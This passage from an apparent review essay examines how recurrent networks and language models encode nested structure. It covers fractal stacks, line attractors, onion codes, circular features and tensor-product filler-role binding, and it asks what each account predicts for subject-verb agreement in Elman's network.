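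The rules below reproduce his layout. The table traces the string *ababcdcd*, in which one complete *abcd* sits between the *b* and *c* of another. The stack column lists the most recent letter first.

| Letter | Operation | State | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (1/2, 1/2) | empty |
| *a* | halve, then add (1/2, 0) | (3/4, 1/4) | A |
| *b* | subtract (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | B |
| *a* | halve, then add (1/2, 0) | (5/8, 1/8) | A, B |
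| *b* | subtract (1/2, 0) | (1/8, 1/8) | B, B |
| *c* | add (0, 1/2) | (1/8, 5/8) | C, B |
| *d* | subtract (0, 1/2), then double | (1/4, 1/4) | B |
| *c* | add (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 3/4) | C |
| *d* | subtract (0, 1/2), then double | (1/2, 1/2) | empty |

The second *a* pushes a new letter onto the stack, halving the old state from (1/4, 1/4) to (1/8, 1/8) to make room for it on top. The first *d* is the matching pop, which removes the top letter and doubles what is left, restoring (1/4, 1/4) exactly. The device then continues the outer sequence from that state.

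Every state is a sum. If $k_1$ is the corner for the top letter, $k_2$ the corner for the one beneath it, and so on down to letter $m$, then

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}k_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}k_2 + \tfrac{1}{8}k_3 + \dots + 2^{-m}k_m + 2^{-m}z_0,$$

with $z_0 = (1/2, 1/2)$. The direction gives the letter and the size gives its place in the stack. Replacing A by C in second place always adds (−1/4, 1/4), whatever letter is on top, so the displacement claim holds. The decoding claim holds only for the top letter. With two letters stored, second-place A gives (7/8, 1/8) under a top A and (3/8, 5/8) under a top C. Exactly halfway between them is (5/8, 3/8), which has C in second place, so no straight line can separate the two cases. The letter becomes linearly readable only after a pop brings it to the top. The LSTM unit that tracked three nested nouns in Lakretz and colleagues' network seems to have used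 a scale-based code of the same general kind.

Tabor also compared his device with Elman's network. In both, the state follows the same figure through every clause, shifted slightly at each level. In Tabor's device, if each interruption follows an *a*, the state after *a* is (3/4, 1/4) at the outer level, (7/8, 1/8) one level down, and (15/16, 1/16) below that. The steps from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* are the same at every level, so the figure keeps its size and shape, but the shift between levels halves from (1/8, −1/8) to (1/16, −1/16). Elman's plots could come from a contracting code of this type as easily as from one that adds a constant vector for depth. The resemblance does not prove that they do, because Tabor designed his device by hand rather than training it.

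In *Dynamical Insight into Structure in Connectionist Models*, Tabor (2009) later trained a network that was partly designed by hand. It has two linear recurrent units, and each input word sets how far the state contracts or expands. Tabor fixed the connections between these two units at zero because he knew that a solution would not need them. After training on every sentence of up to nine words, with at most two levels of embedding, the network was nearly perfect on sentences of 10 to 15 words with up to four levels. It generalised to deeper nesting better than Lakretz and colleagues' networks did, but Tabor says its success might depend on having exactly the ingredients of a fractal stack and no spare units. *Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness* (2013) applies fractal analysis to an ordinary trained SRN, and notes that most earlier evidence for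 learned fractal codes came from simple counting rather than from languages with richer nesting.

All of these codes need more precision with every level. If each level halves an item's contribution, the tenth item down contributes about a thousandth as much as an item on top would. A code along a single line needs even more precision. Tabor cites a construction by Cristopher Moore that stores three symbols with a scale factor of at most one tenth. Extra dimensions reduce the precision needed, because the network can use direction to tell the symbols apart and needs scale only for their order. Each level still requires more precision, however, and any noise in the hidden units sets a soft limit on depth.

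### Adding up evidence along a line

Some trained networks use a nearly additive code. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and plain recurrent networks, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They searched for fixed points and linearised the networks around them, as Rodriguez and colleagues had done twenty years earlier. They found many approximate fixed points along an almost straight line, an arrangement called a line attractor.

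The eigenvalue along such a line is close to 1, and those in other directions are smaller. The state's position along the line therefore persists, while other differences fade. Words with positive or negative meaning push the state one way or the other, so the position keeps a running total:

$$s_t \approx s_{t-1} + a(w_t).$$

Here $a(w)$ is the evidence that word $w$ provides. The total lasts longer the closer the eigenvalue is to 1. At 0.99, an early word's contribution takes about 69 words to fall by half, whereas at 0.5 it halves with every word.

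All three linear claims hold at least approximately for the running total. A given word shifts the total by a similar amount wherever it occurs, the state's final position along the line gives the network's output, and moving the state along the line would change that output. This is the strongest example in support of the view that recurrent networks accumulate information along fixed directions.

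In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), Aitken and colleagues extended the analysis to tasks with more classes. The shape that the fixed points form depends largely on how the classes are related. With $N$ unrelated classes, the fixed points fill a region of $N - 1$ dimensions, because only the differences between the classes' scores matter. Three unrelated topics, for example, give a triangle in a plane. When the classes are ordered, as star ratings are, the network can use fewer dimensions, because evidence for five stars is also partly evidence for four.

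Word order matters less in these tasks than in grammar. A network that only adds a fixed vector for each word gets the same total in any order, so it cannot distinguish *boy who girls chase* from *girls who boy chase*. This matters little for roughly classifying a review as positive or negative, but subject-verb agreement depends on the order. Nesting depth is a count, so an SRN could in principle track it by addition for a few levels. But the network must also track whether each subject whose verb has not yet appeared is singular or plural. That depends on word order, so at least part of what Elman's network did cannot have been simple addition. It could have scaled down its representations of earlier subjects, as a fractal stack does, or used separate directions for each level.

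### Tokens stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found both of these solutions in networks that differed only in size. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat it. After the last token, a single hidden state has to hold the entire sequence. They trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, on a million sequences. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences without error, and all those with 128 units or more repeated about 100%.

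Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about the hidden state by trying to change the stored tokens.

- **A subspace for each position.** They learned a rotation of the hidden space and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position. They then replaced the axes for a position with their values from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the intended mixture of the two.
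- **A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens.** The method was the same, except that changing one token meant replacing the two pairs that contain it.
- **The same token vectors at different sizes.** To change the token at position $j$, they added the difference between the new and old token vectors, multiplied by a scale $s_j$ that depends only on the position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

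The symbol $\odot$ means that each hidden unit has its own scale, and the powers of $\gamma$ are applied unit by unit. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
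| Scaled token vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled vectors work. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 as a control, accuracy fell to 21%. Networks with 512 or more units keep a separate subspace for each position, as the LRH would suggest. The paper's introduction includes the 128-unit network in this group, but the paper's figures for that network show success only for pairs, and only about half the time.

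The GRU's gates, which control how much of each new token enters each unit, explain the difference. In the largest networks, individual gates close sharply at different positions, which freezes some units after the first token, others after the second, and so on. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this second scheme an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one token's contribution to read the next.

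They built a toy model to show how the peeling works. The first token has size 1, the second 0.4 and the third 0.16. If $e_a$ and $e_c$ are perpendicular vectors for the tokens *a* and *c*, the sequence *c, a, c* becomes

$$h = e_c + 0.4\,e_a + 0.16\,e_c = 1.16\,e_c + 0.4\,e_a.$$

The largest part is *c*, so the model outputs *c* and then subtracts $e_c$. This leaves $0.4\,e_a + 0.16\,e_c$, in which *a* is largest. Subtracting $0.4\,e_a$ leaves the final *c*. The method works for any sequence because 0.4 is less than one half, so the next token to be output always has more weight than all the later tokens combined.

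Peeling requires the network to receive its own outputs, since it has to know what to subtract. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks that did not receive them, the networks learned a different code. A linear probe for the whole sequence scored 0.89 on these networks, against 0.01 on the onion networks. On the onion networks, an ordinary non-linear probe scored only 0.04, while a probe designed to peel off one token at a time scored 0.97. So 64 units are enough for a largely linear code, and size alone does not explain the onion code. The onion code was the better solution when feedback made peeling possible, perhaps because a linear code for 30 tokens in about ten positions would need some 300 distinct directions.

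The onion has almost the same mathematical form as Tabor's triangle. Both codes use direction for an item's identity and size for its place, then add the scaled items together. They differ mainly in the order of retrieval. In Tabor's fractal stack, each new item shrinks the older ones, so the latest is largest and comes out first. In the onion, each new item is smaller than the last, so the earliest comes out first, as in a queue. The counting networks of the 1990s also used contraction to store information and expansion to recover it.

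Csordás and colleagues do not draw this connection. They cite Elman's 1990 and 1991 papers as early uses of recurrent networks, but none of the work on counters and fractal stacks by Pollack, Wiles, Rodriguez or Tabor. They still add an important new finding to Tabor's 2000 demonstration that a scale-based stack was possible, which is that ordinary training produces a scale-based queue. They tested this by intervention in five networks of each size.

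They present the onion as a counterexample to their version of the strong LRH, that all concepts have linear encodings. Whether the onion is a counterexample depends on the definition of linear. Their intervention adds a vector that depends on the position and the two tokens but not on the rest of the sequence, and it succeeds 87% of the time in the 64-unit networks. This is good evidence for the displacement claim, but the decoding claim fails. In the toy model with three tokens, sequences that end in *c* have a total of 0.16, 0.56, 1.16 or 1.56 along $e_c$, while the others have 0, 0.4, 1 or 1.4. The two sets of values alternate, so no threshold on that axis separates them.

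The claim that each feature has its own direction fails most clearly, since *c* in first place and *c* in third place share one. This refutes the view that every feature has its own linear subspace, but not Smith's strong form, which allows a few exceptions. The researchers note that the code appeared only in small networks and suits reading a sequence in order but not looking up an arbitrary item. They suspect that larger models may also face pressure to compress, because a language model has far more features than dimensions, but they did not test this.

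### Circles and curves in language models

Some language models use a code of a different shape, arranging the days of the week in a circle. Engels and colleagues described these circles, and similar ones for the months of the year, in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They intervened on the circles and found that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

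If day $k$ is at $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$, with Monday as day 0, then going from Monday to Tuesday shifts the state by (−0.38, 0.78), while going from Thursday to Friday shifts it by (0, −0.87). Moving one day later is therefore a rotation by a seventh of a turn rather than a constant displacement. A rotation is still a linear operation. Its eigenvalues are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so it neither shrinks nor expands the state, which suits a quantity that has to return to its starting point after seven steps. Each day is also linearly readable, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six.

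A second example is counting, the problem Wiles and Elman gave their two-unit networks. A model has to track how many characters the current line contains to predict where it will break in text with a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Neighbouring counts lie close together, as they would on a straight line.

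Bending the line makes individual counts easier to pick out. If the counts 1 to 5 lie along a straight line, no single threshold can isolate 3, because 2 and 4 are on either side of it. If each count $n$ is instead at the point $(n, n^2)$, the rule $n^2 - 6n + 8.5 < 0$ is true only for 3. The left side is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, so a simple linear readout can respond to one particular count. The contracting counters of the 1990s had no such readout for the count itself and needed only to detect when the two counts matched.

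As Csordás and colleagues summarise the debate, the LRH originally combined two ideas, that features are directions and that each feature has one dimension. The circles contradict only the second, and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued in 2024 that the first is more important. On this view, a feature whose values lie on a curve can still be linear, because linearity describes how it combines with other features. The day of the week, for example, has two coordinates in a plane. The model adds its position there to the rest of the hidden state, so replacing Monday with Tuesday adds the same vector whatever the rest of the sentence says.

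Under this broader definition, finding a curve inside a plane proves nothing by itself, because any set of hidden states lies in some linear subspace, if only the whole space. The claim becomes testable if we also require that the subspace is small, that other features do not use it, and that replacing the state's position in it changes only the feature being studied. Engels and colleagues' interventions support part of this for days and months. The onion representation fails the second condition because every position in the sequence uses the same directions.

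Elman's embedding depth could also be a feature of this broader kind. If the spirals he described come from a steady rotation and contraction, successive levels would lie in one plane, and depth would occupy that plane without having a single direction. To test whether depth has its own plane, someone would have to move the state within it and check that the network behaves as if it were one clause deeper, with the subject's number unchanged.

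## Theories of why linear directions form

Elman did not test whether his network represented subject number as a direction, but a linear code might still be likely if the network's design or training favours one.

### The readout argument

When the hidden layer feeds the output units directly, the network can predict the next word correctly only if the information that determines it is linearly readable from the hidden state, as it was in the networks trained on letter strings. In subject-verb agreement, for example, subtracting the output weights for *chases* from those for *chase* gives a linear probe for number, which the network applies after every word. This holds regardless of how the network learned.

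But it applies to the number of the next verb, which can differ from the number of the main subject. The table follows one of Elman's test sentences up to the main verb.

| Words so far | A verb here would agree with | Main subject's number needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| boy | boy | yes |
| boy who | boy (*boy who chases*) | yes |
| boy who boys | boys | no |
| boy who boys chase | boy | yes |

While the readout favours *chase* after *boy who boys*, the network must store the singular number of *boy* where it has no effect on the score, or too little to matter. With another clause inside, as in *boy who boys who dogs see chase*, this stretch lasts four words. The readout argument does not explain how the network stores the number during that time.

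In Elman's network, moreover, the argument applies to the compressing layer before the output, whereas he plotted the main hidden layer. The difference matters because an extra layer can straighten out a code that is not linear. Take the earlier example in which the direction for number reverses inside relative clauses. The plural states are (1, 0) and (−1, 4), and the singular states are (−1, 0) and (1, 4). No linear rule separates them, but two units in the next layer are enough:

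$$a = \sigma\big(10(x - y/2)\big), \qquad b = \sigma\big(10(-x + y/2 - 2)\big).$$

The first unit is active only for the plural state in the main clause, and the second only for the plural state in the relative clause. Their sum is about 1 for plural and 0 for singular, so the output layer can read number linearly even though the main hidden layer does not store it that way.

### What follows from a shared direction

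Park and colleagues' unification assumes the same kind of readout, followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Their theorems also assume that the output vectors for pairs such as *chase* and *chases* or *see* and *sees* already differ in the same direction. They use that direction to derive the probe and, with the causal inner product, the vector to add to the hidden state.

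The theorems do not explain why a shared direction should exist. A model could use one direction to choose correctly between *chase* and *chases* and another to choose between *see* and *sees*, without increasing its softmax prediction loss. The training objective also does not determine the angles between directions, because changing the coordinates of the hidden states and adjusting the output vectors to compensate leaves every probability unchanged. Any tendency towards parallel or perpendicular directions must come from the data or from the way training searches for a solution.

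### How gradient descent could align directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive shared directions from training. In their model, a text fixes some two-valued concepts and leaves others open. For example, *The ruler of a kingdom is a* fixes royalty but leaves gender open until the next word, *king* or *queen*. They assume that the next word always reveals the value of every concept. They also replace the network with two lookup tables. One holds a vector $f(d)$ for each combination $d$ of fixed and open concepts, and the other holds a vector $g(c)$ for each complete set $c$ of concept values. Given $d$, the predicted probability of $c$ is proportional to $\exp(f(d) \cdot g(c))$.

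They give two routes from this model to linear directions. The first concerns contexts that leave a concept open. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the output vectors with the concept on and off, when the other concepts have the values in $c$. Suppose the model has learned that the odds of "on" against "off" are the same whatever those other values are. Then

$$f(d) \cdot \Delta_c = k \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and every } d \text{ that leaves the concept open}.$$

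Any two of these differences have the same dot product with every such context vector, so they must be identical within the space those vectors span, though they may differ outside it. The condition on the odds holds if the concepts are statistically independent.

This route doesn't help much with Elman's verbs, because in his grammar the preceding words have already fixed the verb's number whenever a verb can come next.

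The second route covers contexts that fix the concept. The wrong value then has probability zero, which a softmax can approach only by letting a difference between scores grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem. If $w_1$ is the vector for a context that fixes the concept as "on" and $w_0$ the vector for one that fixes it as "off", each difference has to reduce

$$\exp(-\Delta_c \cdot w_1) + \exp(\Delta_c \cdot w_0).$$

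Gradient descent optimizes every $\Delta_c$ on the same problem, with the same two context vectors. An earlier result shows that gradient descent on such a problem converges in direction to the boundary with the widest margin, wherever it starts, so all the differences end up parallel.

A small case shows how quickly this can happen. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ stand for a plural context and $w_0 = (0, 1)$ for a singular one. Start the difference for *chase* and *chases* at (1, 0) and the difference for *see* and *sees* at (0, −1), so that they are perpendicular. With very small training steps, the first difference is

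$$\big(\ln(t + e),\ -\ln(t + 1)\big)$$

at training time $t$, and the second is the same with $e$ and 1 exchanged. The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 at the start to 0.83 at $t = 1$ and 0.998 at $t = 10$. Both approach the direction (1, −1), which is $w_1 - w_0$.

Jiang and colleagues then let the context vectors change as well. If all the vectors start perpendicular to each other and equal in length, the difference between the two context vectors also aligns with the output differences. This is a step towards the displacement claim about hidden states, but the theorem covers only one pair of contexts, in which every other concept is open.

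Their simulations suggest that the effect extends further. They generated random relationships among three to seven concepts and trained the lookup tables on every possible context. In both tables, the average cosines between differences for the same concept were 0.97 to 1.00. The directions remained linear when they left out some contexts or concept combinations. But the choice of contexts can matter. In an example with three concepts, training on contexts for only two of them left the direction for one concept dependent on the value of another.

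Jiang and colleagues found weaker evidence in a real language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They compared the average difference between the vectors of translated sentences with the differences between the output vectors of word pairs for 27 concepts. The French-Spanish difference aligned better with related word pairs than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. They suggest that language is more complex than their model and that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

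*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, presents this result as showing that prediction and gradient descent naturally compel linear representations. Jiang and colleagues make the weaker claim that the two "promote" such representations, which fits a proof about an isolated part of the training problem. Like Park and colleagues' theorems, the proof covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. In the studies Lee and colleagues catalogue, non-linear codes appeared most often in that layer, even though the theory gives the most reason to expect linear ones there.

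In Elman's network, the last layer is again the one that compresses. The assumption that the next word reveals every concept also fails in the case where evidence is most needed. After *boy who boys*, the next verb shows that *boys* is plural but gives no information about the number of *boy*. The main subject's number therefore isn't a concept in Jiang and colleagues' sense at that point, and their lookup tables have no recurrent connections to carry it to a later word.

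### Binding numbers to subjects

Storing whether each of two subjects is singular or plural raises a separate problem, because a plain sum of "singular" and "plural" would not record which number belongs to which subject. A sum of word vectors loses word order in the same way. Elman described this problem in 1991, using *window* as subject and object as his example, and cited Paul Smolensky, among others, for techniques that bind words to their grammatical roles.

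Smolensky's technique, the tensor product representation, dates from 1987, and he set it out at length in 1990. It encodes a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. The code multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers, and adds the tables together:

$$H = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top.$$

For nested agreement, let "singular" be (1, 2), "plural" (2, 1), "main subject" (1, 0) and "embedded subject" (1, 1). After *boy who girls*, the singular goes with the main subject and the plural with the embedded one:

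$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}(1\ \ 0) + \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}(1\ \ 1) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After *girls who boy*, the result is $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$ instead, so the code distinguishes the two cases. Multiplying the first table by the column (1, −1) gives (1, 2), the vector for "singular", which is the main subject's number. This works because the column's dot product is 1 with the main role's vector and 0 with the embedded role's. Multiplying the same table by (0, 1) gives (2, 1), the vector for the embedded subject's number, "plural".

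Reading the table row by row gives a hidden state with four units, (3, 2, 3, 1). Changing the main subject from singular to plural adds (1, 0, −1, 0), whether the embedded subject is singular or plural. A linear probe with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) gives +1 if the main subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The displacement and decoding claims therefore both hold for each subject.

They hold because the state is linear in the bound pairs. It is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each pair, such as "plural main subject" or "singular embedded subject". The product determines the vector for each pair. A network could instead learn an unrelated vector for every pair, and the state would still be a sum. The product makes the vectors related, because the shifts for the main and embedded subjects are the same filler difference, (1, −1), multiplied by different role vectors.

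A linear readout can recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the embedded role were (2, 0), it would point in the same direction as the main role and differ only in size. The two numbers would then lie on one axis, where no threshold could recover the smaller one. The magnitude-based codes of the counting and sequence networks are thus an extreme case of filler–role binding.

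### Filler–role structure in trained networks

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. In August 2026, two papers argued that ordinary networks learn them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) used a method called DISCOVER. The researcher chooses a set of fillers and roles, and a second model learns filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear transformation to approximate the original network's hidden states as closely as possible. The researcher then replaces the real states with these approximations and counts how often the original network still gives the right answer.

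They first trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the imitations worked in at least 97.3% of cases on average for every combination of task and network. They worked badly when all letters had the same role, and also when a letter's role was defined by its two neighbours. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles and the position scheme only 21, so the number of adjustable values does not explain the position scheme's success.

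They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar, replacing its internal vectors for the varying part of the input at every layer. With roles suited to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

To test whether the model used this structure, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for one filler–role pair and added the vector for another. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. In one kind, the model had to put a past-tense sentence into the present, and the edit moved a relative clause from the object to the subject. In some of these sentences, the verb inside the clause then had to become plural to agree with its new noun. Edits that moved relative clauses succeeded 95.8% of the time. This is causal evidence that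 a change of role can control a verb's number, though the model was a transformer with a separate vector for each word. Role changes worked much less well when the researchers edited only the vectors of the words that moved.

These results are consistent with either a true product or a list of unrelated vectors, one for each pair. To distinguish the two, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs, such as C in third place, while fitting the imitation, then tested it on inputs containing those pairs. If the network gave each pair an unrelated vector, the imitation could only guess which of the $n$ withheld fillers belonged in which place, with a $1/n!$ chance of being right. It did clearly better for most networks and tasks. The exceptions were the transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This is the strongest evidence for the multiplicative part of the theory, but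 it does not identify the exact rule, because the final linear transformation allows the method to imitate several other binding schemes too.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argued that the same structure explains why several popular methods of interpretation work. The argument for analogies is typical. Take the sequences 2 1 7 and 2 5 7, which differ only in second place. In the difference between their codes, everything cancels except

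$$(f_5 - f_1) \otimes r_{\text{2nd}},$$

and the same vector separates 3 1 0 from 3 5 0. Linear probes work because recovering a filler is a linear operation. Sparse autoencoders find features that correspond to filler–role pairs, and activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, swaps one bound filler for another.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on networks that copied or reversed six-digit sequences, including plain recurrent networks of the kind Elman introduced. On average across three architectures and two tasks, the imitations produced the correct output 99.97% of the time and accounted for 94% of the variance in the hidden states. On simple English sentences, they accounted for over 60% of the variance in three large language models. Patching those models with vectors built from the imitations gave nearly the same results at each layer and word as ordinary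 patching (correlations of at least 0.9998).

These derivations support the additive part of the theory more than the product part. The terms in the analogy would cancel equally well if the vectors for "5 in second place" and "1 in second place" were unrelated. McCoy and colleagues consider such a code unlikely in a language model because it would need a separate vector for every word in every position. But Elman's network could have used such a code, since it had only two grammatical numbers and a few levels of clause to store.

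The recurrent networks also illustrate the difference between a filler–role code and a linearly readable one. Probes for each position were nearly perfect on the plain recurrent networks but missed some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. Zhang and McCoy report that imitations of the GRUs and LSTMs could still reach perfect accuracy. The probes they derived from the imitations failed at the same positions as the trained probes, as expected if some roles were nearly dependent on others.

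### Predictions for nested agreement

The theories of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues predict at most that, after a model reads *boy who girls*, its last layer has a direction for the grammatical number of the next verb. They make no prediction about the stored number of *boy*. The other accounts do, and the table compares their predictions for a state that holds two subjects.

| Code | Constant shift for main subject's number | Linear probe for main subject's number | Can predict a noun in a new role |
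|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per feature, without roles | yes | no | no |
| Unrelated vector for each pair | yes | yes, if the vectors are independent | no |
| Tensor product, independent roles | yes | yes | yes |
| Tensor product, roles that differ only in size | yes | only if its role is the larger | yes |

The first code cannot support correct agreement, because it confuses *boy who girls* with *girls who boy*. The other three would each produce a constant shift, so finding one in Elman's network would not distinguish them. A probe could identify the last code, but only predictions for new combinations can distinguish the second from the third.

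There is some reason to expect filler–role structure in any SRN. If the hidden state stays close to a reference point $h^*$, the linear approximation from the analysis of fixed points gives

$$h_t \approx h^* + \sum_{k \ge 0} J^k\, D\,W\,(x_{t-k} - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ is an average input. Each word contributes its own vector, and the matrix $J^k$ transforms it according to how many words ago it came. The word is the filler and its distance from the present is the role. If $J$ shrinks everything towards one direction, the roles soon differ mainly in size. If it rotates states as well, they can stay distinguishable for longer.

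But an untrained network would have this structure too. Its roles also differ from those that agreement requires, since the main verb must agree with its subject whether the subject is one word back or ten. An eigenvalue near 1 could preserve the subject's grammatical number over any distance, but it would add the numbers of later nouns to the same total. To distinguish *boy* from *girls* by grammatical role, the network has to treat a noun differently depending on the words before it, which requires the non-linear function $\sigma$. McCoy and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. At the full stop after a complex sentence, roles based on word order fitted the internal vectors better than roles based on syntax, but on the grammar tasks GPT-OSS needed roles based on sentence structure.

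Elman's vocabulary is large enough to test for grammatical roles. One could fit filler and role vectors to the states after openings such as *boy who girls* and *dogs who cat*, leaving out every sentence with *cats* as the main subject, and then predict the state after *cats who boy*. The number of words between the subject and its verb would have to vary across the fitted sentences, so that "main subject" did not always mean "three words ago". The predictions would also have to be more accurate for the trained network than for the same network with its initial weights.
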